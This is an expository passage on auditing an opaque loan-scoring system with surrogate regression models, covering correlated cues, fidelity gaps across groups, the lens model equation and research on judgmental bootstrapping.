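The obvious solution, putting both cues in the regression, makes the estimated weights less precise. When two cues correlate at r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, all else equal. At r = 0.95 the factor is 10.3, so 3,000 applications estimate the weights about as precisely as 290 would with uncorrelated cues.

Mason and Perreault (1991), in *Collinearity, Power, and Interpretation of Multiple Regression Analysis*, ran regressions on 28,800 simulated samples to find out when correlation between cues makes the estimated weights unreliable. With 250 cases and an R² of at least 0.75, a correlation of 0.95 had virtually no effect on how well the regression recovered the true weights. With 30 cases and an R² of 0.25, at least 88 percent of the time the regression failed to detect a cue that mattered. An auditor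 with thousands of cases and a good fit can therefore mostly ignore the common rule of thumb that a variance inflation factor above 10 is a sign of trouble.

If an auditor's data leave out age, and age is correlated with credit history, the weight on credit history will absorb its effect. Collecting more applications will make the estimate of that weight more precise but won't remove the bias. Mason and Perreault point out that dropping one of two correlated cues to make the regression more stable causes the same bias, unless the dropped cue's true weight is zero.

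Recording more cues also carries a risk, because regression can give a large weight to a cue the judge never saw. Hoffman describes a case in which a cue gets a weight of −0.566 although its correlation with the judgments is zero. This could happen if a test score reflected knowledge and speed equally, but the judge cared only about knowledge and learned about it from an interview. A regression on the test score and a separate measure of speed would give speed a negative weight, because subtracting speed from the score gives a better estimate of knowledge. That weight would improve the predictions even though the judge did not penalize fast workers.

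The auditor can find out more directly whether the lender's system uses age by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in age, provided she avoids absurd cases such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

### Rare rules

Correlated cues make a wrong surrogate look right across the whole caseload. A surrogate can also be right about nearly everyone and miss a rule that applies to very few. Suppose the lender's system adds three standard deviations to the score of anyone who works for the lender's parent company, and that this is one applicant in 1,000. The rule's contribution to a score is 3 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so, if the rule is unrelated to the other cues, it adds

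3² × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.009

to the variance, or about 0.9 percent. A formula with an R² of 0.91 that omits the rule entirely would still have an R² of 0.90. No auditor would suspect favouritism from a difference like that.

She may never see a case to which the rule applies. A random sample of 1,000 applications contains no such case with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 0.37. The probability falls to 0.05 with 3,000 applications and to 0.01 with about 4,600. Even then, she might have only a handful of examples from which to work out what the cases have in common.

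If the auditor's sample includes a favoured applicant, that applicant should be easy to spot. At an R² of 0.91, the standard deviation of the residuals is 0.3 times that of the scores, so the favoured applicant's residual is about ten times the usual size and would be at or near the top of a sorted list. The rule barely affects R² because R² averages over everybody. A rule that moved one applicant in 1,000 by a tenth as much would be nearly invisible in the list as well, and the auditor would have to guess what it was and construct cases to test it.

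All of this assumes that nobody is trying to fool her, and a system built to mislead such an audit can do so.

### Fidelity across groups

A surrogate may also fit a model's judgments less closely for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on four data sets, covering income, the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They fitted surrogates to these models and compared the surrogates' fidelity by sex or race.

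The differences were largest for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar. LIME's surrogates matched the network's predictions 21.4 percentage points less often for the racial group with the worst fit than they did on average. The shortfall was 13.5 points for a generalized additive model and 11.5 for a decision tree. On the reoffending data, the shortfall was always below one point. The group with the worst fit was not always the smallest, and surrogates with fewer cues sometimes had larger gaps.

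Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Fitting the decision trees to data with equal numbers from each group made little difference overall. Balagopalan and colleagues found that retraining the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more alike reduced the average gap between groups in agreement with the tree from 7.4 points to 0.8, but increased the gap in AUC from 5.8 points to 7.0.

The paper also includes a theorem that is probably more useful to an auditor than the percentages. In any group, the average score equals the average prediction plus the average residual, so the gap between two groups' scores equals the gap in predictions plus the gap in residuals. Suppose the lender's system gives men an average of 60 and women an average of 54, while the formula predicts 58 and 56. The formula shows only two points of the six-point gap. The other four are in the residuals, which average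 +2 for men and −2 for women. An auditor who published the formula alone would report a third of the disparity, even though the formula is, on average, off by the same amount for both sexes.

She can recover the rest of the gap by comparing average residuals by group or by adding sex to the formula as a cue. If she adds sex, ordinary least squares makes the average residual zero for both men and women in the fitting data, so the formula shows the whole gap. The weight on sex would measure the disparity that remains after accounting for the other cues. It would not show that the system had access to anyone's sex, just as a weight on speed did not show that the judge had seen the speed.

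Other researchers have continued this work. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same measures of the gap, and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) studies the question in language models, where it found little earlier research. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports differences in image classification too, where maps of the image regions that drive a classifier's output were less precise for men than for women.

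### Rudin's argument for replacing the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use transparent models instead. As Balagopalan and colleagues summarize her point, an explanation without perfect fidelity is by definition incorrect for some cases. One with perfect fidelity computes the same thing as the black box, so the lender may as well use the explanation itself.

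There is evidence that imperfect explanations do harm. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people became more likely to trust a bad model after seeing explanations of it, even when the model was clearly wrong. The 2026 survey describes a study by Lünich and Keller in which students thought equally biased decisions were fairer when the explanation was a simplified decision tree than when it was more complex. A readable surrogate could reassure people in the same way, whatever the residual contains.

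Still, some of the errors covered by "incorrect for some cases" matter much more than others. The auditor's formula was off by two to six points for each of the five applicants in her first table, so strictly it was wrong about all of them. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 65, the formula and the system make the same decision about all five. With a cut-off of 62, the system rejects applicant C, with a score of 60, while the formula's score of 64 would mean approval. C deserves an explanation that the formula cannot provide, and the residual shows the auditor this. Rudin's objection is strongest against someone who gives C the formula as the reason for the decision.

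The other half of her argument holds for what a model computes, but not always for whether people can understand it. A lender that replaced a random forest with Vidal and Schiffer's equivalent tree would gain no transparency if the tree were too large to read.

Whether a readable model performs well enough is an empirical question, and Rudin is optimistic when the data are tables of meaningful features. Lending suits her argument, because a lender seems to have little reason to keep its system if a formula with three cues predicts repayment equally well. Free text is harder, because a court that replaced its opaque AI judge with Weller and Barkett's readable regression on human rights cases would still depend on a language model to code the features.

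Many auditors have no say in which model is used. A regulator may be able to inspect a lender's decisions but not design its software, and a journalist or a rejected applicant has even less power. Companies often keep their models secret, as the makers of the COMPAS risk score do. Researchers cannot find out how human judges set bail by replacing them with a rule list. Even if a lender took Rudin's advice tomorrow, anyone who wanted to compensate the applicants wronged by the old system would still have to study that system's decisions.

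## The lens model equation

The loan auditor cannot tell from her surrogate's fit whether the part of the system's judgments it fails to explain makes the system more or less accurate. To find out, she needs the criterion, a record of what borrowers repaid. The lens model equation, which psychologists worked out in 1964, divides a judge's accuracy into a part due to the modelled cues and a part due to the residuals.

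The equation quantifies Brunswik's picture of a lens, which has the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right, and a column of cues between them. The lines that fan out from the criterion to the cues represent each cue's *ecological validity*, the strength of its relation to the criterion, and the lines that converge from the cues on the judgment represent cue utilization. An arc over the top joins the criterion and the judgment directly and represents *achievement*, the correlation between the two, written r<sub>a</sub>. Kaufmann and colleagues emphasize the symmetry of the picture. Hammond's "principle of parallel concepts" requires a researcher to describe the environment and the judge in the same terms, which here means two regressions on the same cues.

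Hammond's study of ten clinicians shows why both sides of the lens model matter. His linear models predicted the clinicians' estimates of intelligence well, but the median correlation between those estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was only 0.47. The clinicians may have weighted the inkblot responses badly, or the responses may be a poor guide to IQ, and these explanations cannot be distinguished by modeling the clinicians alone.

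### From two regressions to one equation

Suppose an auditor has both the judgments and the true outcomes for a set of cases. She regresses each on the same cues by ordinary least squares, with a constant. Let Ŷ<sub>e</sub> be the weighted sum of cues that best predicts the criterion, and Ŷ<sub>s</sub> the weighted sum that best predicts the judgments, which is the surrogate. Then

criterion = Ŷ<sub>e</sub> + ε<sub>e</sub>

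judgment = Ŷ<sub>s</sub> + ε<sub>s</sub>

Next she rescales the criterion and the judgments so that each has a variance of 1. This changes no correlation, and it makes r<sub>a</sub> equal to the covariance of the two (the average product of their deviations from their means). Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms:

r<sub>a</sub> = cov(Ŷ<sub>e</sub>, Ŷ<sub>s</sub>) + cov(Ŷ<sub>e</sub>, ε<sub>s</sub>) + cov(ε<sub>e</sub>, Ŷ<sub>s</sub>) + cov(ε<sub>e</sub>, ε<sub>s</sub>)

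The two middle terms are zero. Least squares makes the judge's residual ε<sub>s</sub> uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. Ŷ<sub>e</sub> is such a sum, even though its weights come from the environment and not from the judge. The same reasoning applies to ε<sub>e</sub> and Ŷ<sub>s</sub>.

Each remaining covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Ŷ<sub>e</sub> is R<sub>e</sub>, the multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion, because R<sub>e</sub>² is the share of the criterion's variance that the regression reproduces and the total variance is 1. The residual has the rest of the variance, so its standard deviation is √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²). The judge's side works the same way with R<sub>s</sub>. If G is the correlation between the two predictions and C is the correlation between the two residuals,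 then

r<sub>a</sub> = G·R<sub>e</sub>·R<sub>s</sub> + C·√(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)·√(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

| Symbol | Name | Correlation between |
|---|---|---|
| r<sub>a</sub> | achievement | judgment and criterion |
| R<sub>e</sub> | environmental predictability | criterion and its prediction from the cues |
| R<sub>s</sub> | consistency | judgment and its prediction from the cues |
| G | matching | the two predictions |
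| C | unmodelled agreement | the two residuals |

This form of the equation began in a referee's report. *Psychological Review* had sent a paper by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch to Ledyard Tucker, a specialist in the mathematics of psychological measurement. Tucker found nothing wrong with the manuscript but worked out a simpler version of its equation to help the authors. Hammond liked it so much that he urged the editor to publish the review. Tucker was astonished, and made G the focus of the rewritten review. Thomas Stewart, a former student of Tucker's, passes on Hammond's account in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004, Volume 19* (2004).

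Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a "mathematical identity". Like the split of a single judgment into prediction and residual, it holds for any judge, but it depends on how the auditor ran the regressions. If she used ridge regression or applied frozen weights to held-out cases, the middle terms are usually not exactly zero. She can then report them alongside the other two, or refit both regressions by least squares on the held-out cases.

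### A worked example

Suppose that the lender once approved every applicant for a trial period and recorded what percentage of each loan came back. The auditor regresses that percentage and the system's scores on the same cues, and finds R<sub>e</sub> = 0.70, R<sub>s</sub> = 0.90, G = 0.80 and C = 0.30. Then

modelled part = 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.504

residual part = 0.30 × √0.51 × √0.19 = 0.30 × 0.714 × 0.436 = 0.093

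achievement = 0.504 + 0.093 = 0.597

So about 16 percent of the system's achievement comes from what the surrogate leaves out. If the system weighted the cues in the best proportions, G would be 1 and achievement would rise to 0.723, with everything else unchanged. The residual part could not exceed 0.311 even if C were 1, because the surrogate leaves only 19 percent of the variance in the scores unexplained. If C were −0.30, the residual part would reduce achievement to 0.411.

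Calling R<sub>s</sub> "consistency" can be misleading. If a system foresaw exactly what percentage every borrower would repay, its judgments would equal the criterion. The two regressions would then be identical, with G = 1, C = 1 and R<sub>s</sub> = R<sub>e</sub> = 0.70. The modelled part would be 0.49 and the residual part 0.51, which add up to 1. Judged by R<sub>s</sub>, this perfect system would look less consistent than the lender's actual one. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) treats 1 − R<sub>s</sub>² as a measure of a judge's inconsistency, which is reasonable only if the cues cover everything the judge responds to and the model has the right form.

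G can also mislead. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) point out in *Error Parsing* that correlations among the cues can affect G more than the judge's weights do. Among the lender's applicants, age and length of credit history correlate at 0.95. If repayment depends only on credit history and the system uses only age, G is 0.95 even though the two sets of weights rely on different cues.

Like any correlation, all five quantities are also unaffected by constant errors, such as every score being 20 points too low. Hall and Oppenheimer had 109 people predict how many runs baseball pitchers had allowed in 25 games, once from hits and walks and once with strikeouts added. Adding strikeouts slightly improved the average error, from 1.95 runs to 1.83, but slightly worsened the squared correlation between predictions and results, from 0.46 to 0.43. Hall and Oppenheimer prefer absolute errors. They also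 describe an expanded lens model by Stewart and Lusk, which keeps the correlations and adds two terms for bias, one for a difference in averages and one for a difference in spread.

### What the correlation between residuals can mean

A positive C means that applicants whom the system scores higher than the surrogate predicts also tend to repay more than the cues predict. Karelaia and Hogarth give two possible reasons. First, the regressions may omit a cue. Some applicants' covering letters might mention a firm job offer, for example, which raises both their scores and their repayments. Second, the system may have learned a nonlinear relation. Perhaps repayment drops sharply once debt passes 40 percent of income, and the system's scores drop at the same point. A straight line misses both drops, so the two residuals move together. The auditor can test either explanation by adding the suspected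 cue or curve to both regressions. If the explanation is correct and complete, C should fall to about zero.

Even when C is clearly positive, the two residuals may have little variance in common. The shared proportion is C squared, which in the worked example is 9 percent of the variance in the judge's residual, or under 2 percent of the total variance in the scores. The other 91 percent of the residual variance has no linear relation to the unpredicted part of repayment, and the equation does not identify its source.

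For the same reason, the judge's residual can be systematic even when C is near zero. A C near zero shows only that this residual does not track the criterion's residual. Consider again the system that takes six points off everyone from a certain district, and suppose that the surrogate leaves out only this penalty. The system would apply the penalty every time it scored the same file, so none of the residual would be random. If people from the district repay just as well as their income, debt and payment record predict, the penalty is unrelated to ε<sub>e</sub> and C is zero. An auditor who dismissed the residual as harmless noise would then miss a penalty that has no basis in repayment, the kind she should worry about most. If people from the district repay better than predicted, C is negative. A positive C does not rule out a problem either, because the residual might reflect age, which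 could help to predict repayment and still be unlawful to use.

C can also be zero because two effects cancel. For example, the system might correctly reward job offers but wrongly penalize the district, and the sum of the two effects could be unrelated to repayment.

Random error makes C even harder to interpret, because any randomness in the judgments or the criterion goes into the residuals and weakens the correlation between them. If half the variance of each residual were random, a correlation of 0.40 between the systematic parts would produce a C of only 0.20. C is also imprecise in small samples. With 88 cases and no real relation between the residuals, C would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

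The lens model equation applies whether or not the judge is a person, and Laubrock computes all its terms, including C, for language models' answers and for probes of their activations.

### When there is no criterion

Often the true outcomes are unknown or don't exist. Doherty and colleagues explain that a researcher can still compute the judge's weights and R<sub>s</sub> in these cases, but not r<sub>a</sub> or G. R<sub>e</sub> and C also require the true outcomes.

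An auditor who has no outcome data may be able to compare the judge with a panel instead. Doherty and colleagues describe Roose and Doherty's study of faculty pay at Bowling Green State University, which followed a claim of sex bias. Nobody knew the correct salaries. Forty-two faculty members assigned salaries to 175 profiles that did not show sex, and the researchers fitted an equation to each person's assignments. They then applied all 42 equations to the records of 349 actual colleagues and compared the average result with each colleague's real salary. The differences indicated a modest sex bias, and the university's vice president adjusted salaries based on the data. This method relies on the panel's own policy being fair. If the panel undervalued a kind of work that women did more often, its equations would too, and the comparison would understate the bias.

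The equation also works when a second judge takes the place of the criterion. Agreement between the two is then

r = G·R<sub>s1</sub>·R<sub>s2</sub> + C·√(1 − R<sub>s1</sub>²)·√(1 − R<sub>s2</sub>²)

where G is now the correlation between the two surrogates' predictions. Two judges may disagree because they have different policies, which lowers G, or because their policies explain only part of what they do, which lowers R<sub>s1</sub> or R<sub>s2</sub>. In another study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 managers of insurance agencies judged 200 job applicants from profiles with 66 cues. On held-out cases, R<sub>s</sub> ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. At face value, even if the managers at the two extremes had weighted the cues identically, the modelled part of their agreement would be only 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.32. The managers' averaged judgments had an R<sub>s</sub> of 0.74, higher than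 any individual's, presumably because some of their individual quirks cancelled out.

People who disagree have trouble telling these causes apart. After a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971, negotiators from both sides re-enacted the bargaining for researchers and rated 25 possible contracts that differed on four issues. The negotiators had known each other for years and were confident they understood their counterparts' policies, but the fitted weights showed they did not. Doherty and colleagues also cite Brehmer's argument that inconsistency makes such conflicts worse, because people who see no pattern in an opponent's judgments tend to suspect sinister motives.

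Doherty and colleagues leave out the term with C because it is usually small. An auditor who compares two AI systems should keep it, because two systems trained on the same past decisions might share a tendency that no recorded cue captures. A positive C between their residuals would suggest this, even without data on outcomes.

### Judges who use different cues

So far both regressions have used the same cues. A loan officer who interviews applicants has information that a system reading application forms does not, so models of the two would naturally use different cues. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, extended the equation to cover regressions with different cues.

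The derivation above shows why the equation needs extending. The middle terms vanished because each prediction was a weighted sum of the same cues that the other regression had used. With different cues, the officer's residual may correlate with the system's prediction, and all four terms stay:

r = R<sub>1</sub>·R<sub>2</sub>·corr(Ŷ<sub>1</sub>, Ŷ<sub>2</sub>) + R<sub>1</sub>·√(1 − R<sub>2</sub>²)·corr(Ŷ<sub>1</sub>, ε<sub>2</sub>) + √(1 − R<sub>1</sub>²)·R<sub>2</sub>·corr(ε<sub>1</sub>, Ŷ<sub>2</sub>) + √(1 − R<sub>1</sub>²)·√(1 − R<sub>2</sub>²)·corr(ε<sub>1</sub>, ε<sub>2</sub>)

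Let the system be judge 1, with R<sub>1</sub> = 0.90, and the officer judge 2, with R<sub>2</sub> = 0.80. If the correlations in the four terms are 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, the terms are 0.360, 0.162, 0 and 0.026, which sum to a correlation of 0.548 between the two judges. The second term is positive because the part of the officer's judgments that her own cues don't explain correlates with the prediction from the system's cues. She is probably responding to something on the application form, or something closely related to it, that the auditor left off the list of her cues.

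The auditor could avoid the extra terms and restore the simpler equation by putting every cue into both regressions. But the system's regression might then give weight to the officer's impression of an applicant, which the system never received.

### What lens model studies have found

To collect results from lens model research, Karelaia and Hogarth examined some 200 works and kept the 78 papers, dating from 1954 to 2006, that reported all or nearly all the terms of the equation. These papers covered 259 task environments, each a judgment task under one set of conditions. On average, an environment had 19 judges who made 88 judgments each, and the total was almost 320,000 judgments. Few papers reported figures for individual judges, so Karelaia and Hogarth analyzed each environment's average. The averages given here come from their 2007 working paper. The version they published later used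 a slightly different collection, 249 environments from 86 papers.

Mean achievement was 0.55 and mean environmental predictability was 0.79. The table gives the other three terms for all environments and for several contrasting groups.

| Environments | G | R<sub>s</sub> | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Experimenter gave the cues | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Judges had to find or infer the cues | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
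| Novices | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Judges could learn over repeated trials | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| No such chance to learn | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

The equation gives an achievement of 0.53 instead of 0.55 when applied to the averages for all environments, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

The overall C of 0.05, which suggests that judges know almost nothing beyond what a linear model captures, is partly a result of how researchers designed the studies. At least 208 of the environments were laboratory tasks. Many experimental papers reported no C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero. They considered this reasonable given how experimenters generated the data. If an experimenter computes the criterion from the displayed cues with a linear formula and adds random error, a judge has nothing else to know.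 The average is therefore weak evidence about judges who work from real files.

C was larger where judges had to find or infer the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that these judges relied on information missing from the investigators' models. Among tasks with more than three cues, judges who found their own cues had a lower R<sub>s</sub> than judges who received them (0.75 against 0.83) but were more accurate (0.62 against 0.46). Some of that advantage came from better matching, since their G was 0.80 against 0.67. These comparisons are between different studies, so the tasks may have differed in other ways. Still, an AI system that reads whole applications is more like a judge who finds the cues than one who receives them, and an auditor should not assume that its C will be near zero.

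Experts had the highest C in the table. Putting their averages into the equation gives a modelled part of about 0.42 and a residual part of about 0.06, so the residual part accounts for roughly 13 percent of their achievement, compared with about 2 percent for novices. Experts did not have higher achievement overall, though their tasks were less predictable from the cues. After allowing for predictability and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their policies more consistently than novices but did not match the environment any better.

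A later meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, criticizes this one for not correcting for measurement error. It covers 49 tasks from 31 studies, leaving out those in which judges received feedback or could learn. Correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies raised the estimates of the terms and reduced the differences between studies. However, the analysis excluded C because earlier work had put its average at only 0.08. Random error dilutes C more directly than the other terms, so the correction might have mattered more for C than for them.

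Karelaia and Hogarth also report the product G·R<sub>e</sub>, which is the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the criterion. It averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges, so linear models of the judges were typically more accurate than the judges. In the lending example, the system is more accurate than its surrogate (a correlation of 0.597 compared with 0.56) because the system's residual contains some information about who will repay.

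## When a model of the judge beats the judge

The linear models in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection typically outperformed the judges they modeled, even though their only information about outcomes came from the judges' own decisions. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a model *judgmental bootstrapping*, after the phrase "pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps".

The usual explanation is that human judges are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, remarks that a clinician "has his days": boredom, fatigue or illness can lead the same person to judge the same case differently on different days. Such random error can only reduce accuracy. A regression on hundreds of judgments recovers the weights the clinician typically gives the cues, and the formula applies them identically every time. But the formula also omits anything valid the clinician does beyond weighting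 the cues, so bootstrapping helps only if removing the random error improves accuracy more than losing that knowledge reduces it.

### The condition for a gain

Goldberg worked out the exact condition from the lens model equation. The surrogate's achievement is G·R<sub>e</sub>, because its own R<sub>s</sub> is 1 and it has no residual. The gain, written Δ, is that figure minus the judge's achievement:

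Δ = G·R<sub>e</sub> − r<sub>a</sub> = G·R<sub>e</sub>·(1 − R<sub>s</sub>) − C·√(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)·√(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

The model beats the judge when the first term is larger than the second. In the lending example, G is 0.80, R<sub>e</sub> is 0.70 and R<sub>s</sub> is 0.90, so the first term is 0.056 and the second is 0.311 × C. They are equal when C is 0.18. The system's C is 0.30, so the system beats its surrogate by 0.037.

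Setting Δ to zero and solving for C gives the break-even value for any judge:

break-even C = G · R<sub>e</sub>/√(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) · √((1 − R<sub>s</sub>)/(1 + R<sub>s</sub>))

The table keeps the lending example's G and R<sub>e</sub> and varies R<sub>s</sub>.

| R<sub>s</sub> | Surrogate's gain if C is zero | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.224 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.112 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
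| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

When a surrogate fits its judge very closely, it can hardly improve on the judge, and even a slightly positive C puts the judge ahead.

### Clinicians and personality profiles

Goldberg tested bootstrapping on data from Paul Meehl, a psychologist who had reported in a 1954 book that statistical formulas were at least as accurate as clinicians in some 20 studies. Meehl had gathered the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. About half the patients had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Clinicians believed that this diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, so the task seemed hard for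 a weighted sum.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the clinician they came from. Their margins were small, at most 0.07, but the four clinicians who beat their models did so by no more than about 0.01. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the other nine-tenths, the model still beat the clinician in 72 percent of the comparisons.

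His figures fit the condition. Averaged over the clinicians, G was 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> 0.46 and R<sub>s</sub> 0.77, so the break-even C was about 0.13. The actual C was lower, at 0.08. In one sample of 181 patients, C was 0.19 and the typical clinician beat the model by 0.067.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model, and a model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse (0.33). Averaging had already cancelled much of the random error and many individual quirks, so a model had less error left to remove. This raised R<sub>s</sub> to 0.89 and lowered the break-even C to about 0.09. Averaging also raised C itself to 0.13, which meant that replacing the ratings with a model discarded more of the clinicians' knowledge.

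All these correlations are low, and a regression of the actual diagnoses on the 11 scores reached a correlation of 0.46. Goldberg therefore recommended bootstrapping only where nobody has usable records of outcomes. An organization that has such records should model the outcomes directly.

### Graduate admissions and random weights

Robyn Dawes reported a similar gain in 1971 for the graduate admissions committee mentioned earlier, from the University of Oregon's psychology department. In spring 1969, the faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's ratings, while the predictions of a linear model of the committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.25.

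This is weak evidence on its own. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports in a footnote that the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, and that only 23 of the 111 students had ratings Dawes could use. With 23 students, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted everyone in the sample, so its ratings covered a narrower range than they would have for all applicants, which tends to lower a correlation.

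At first Dawes explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg did: the judge follows valid principles badly, and the model extracts those principles, provided that the judge's departures from them are not systematically related to the cues. A year later, Dawes quoted his own explanation and wrote, "I was wrong." He had wondered whether the judge's weights mattered at all, and had asked a research assistant to replace them with random ones. The assistant put the cues on a common scale, gave each weight the sign that common sense suggested, and drew its size at random, 10,000 times for each task. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, reporting correlations with the true outcome.

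| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
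| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The random models outperformed the judges' models in three of the five tasks, though Dawes's 1972 paper reports that they did so in every example. They came very close in the psychiatric task and fell clearly behind in the ellipse task, where people had learned an artificial rule from repeated feedback. Models with equal weights beat the judges' models in all five tasks.

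This happens because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change, provided that the signs stay the same. For example, if two uncorrelated cues are on a common scale, a formula that counts the first cue double and one that counts the second double make predictions that correlate 0.80. If the cues correlate 0.50, the predictions correlate 0.93. Decision theorists call this a *flat maximum* because accuracy falls slowly as the weights move away from the best ones. Equal weights do better than the average set of random weights because the random errors in different sets cancel when the sets are added together.

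When a surrogate beats its judge, this is poor evidence that the judge weighted the cues well. The judge may have done little more than recognize whether each cue counts for or against the outcome. Dawes concluded that linear models are useful for making decisions but are "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit almost anything.

Bootstrapping also cannot correct a bad policy. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will contain it too. If the lender's system penalizes missed payments twice as heavily as repayment records justify, the auditor's formula will do the same. In an extreme case, three pathologists studied biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The pathologists' ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, and Kaufmann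 and Wittmann put the gain from modelling those ratings at −0.01. But the features the pathologists had recorded from the same slides did predict survival when their weights were fitted to survival times by regression.

### How often bootstrapping works

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the condition for a gain with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". He thought people could therefore apply it blindly where they had no outcomes to check. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) counted 11 comparisons. The model was more accurate than the judge in eight, less accurate in one and about as accurate in two.

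Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 35 studies with 52 judgment tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices. They left out studies in which judges received feedback, because judges seldom get any in practice. They calculated Δ for each task, then averaged these values, giving more weight to tasks with more judges.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Average Δ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
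| Expert judges | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Novice judges | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Objective criterion, such as actual sales | 33 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Test score or diagnosis as criterion | 15 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Another person's judgment as criterion | 4 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |

They conclude that bootstrapping works best with an objective criterion, but the intervals overlap so much that the table barely supports this. The advantage for novices is also less certain than it looks. Two of the largest values, 0.73 and 0.67, come from a single study in which eight students predicted other people's attitude scores. According to a note in the table, Camerer gave that study a Δ of only 0.08. Without those two values, the average for novices falls to about 0.10, and their average on psychological tasks falls from 0.29 to about 0.08.

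The paper's text counts 42 of the 52 tasks as wins for the model, but the values in its tables are above zero for only 35, at zero for six and below zero for 11. Some of the zeros may be small gains that were rounded down. Even so, the model failed to help in roughly a third of the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Camerer's advice to apply it blindly.

Kaufmann and Wittmann then recalculated the gain for 44 of the tasks, using lens model terms that Kaufmann and colleagues had corrected for measurement error and other flaws. The average gain rose from 0.07 to 0.23, but the uncorrected 0.07 is the safer estimate for two reasons. First, error in the recorded outcomes cannot explain much of the difference. It shrinks the judge's correlation and the surrogate's by the same factor, so it would have to make up about nine-tenths of the variance in the outcomes to reduce the gain from 0.23 to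 0.07. Second, the corrected figure seems to come from terms already averaged across tasks, and a product of averages can differ a good deal from an average of products.

The models fell furthest short of the judges in a study by Grebstein, in which clinicians and students estimated IQ from ten features of patients' responses to the Rorschach test. Δ was −0.17 and −0.14 for the clinicians and −0.19 for the students. Whatever the judges did beyond a weighted sum evidently helped them. However, each judge saw only 30 profiles, or three per cue, and Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they beat equal weights on new cases. The insurance agency managers in Roose and Doherty's study also beat their models (−0.08), as did polygraph examiners (−0.06). Models of weather forecasters tied with the forecasters on all four temperature and rainfall tasks.

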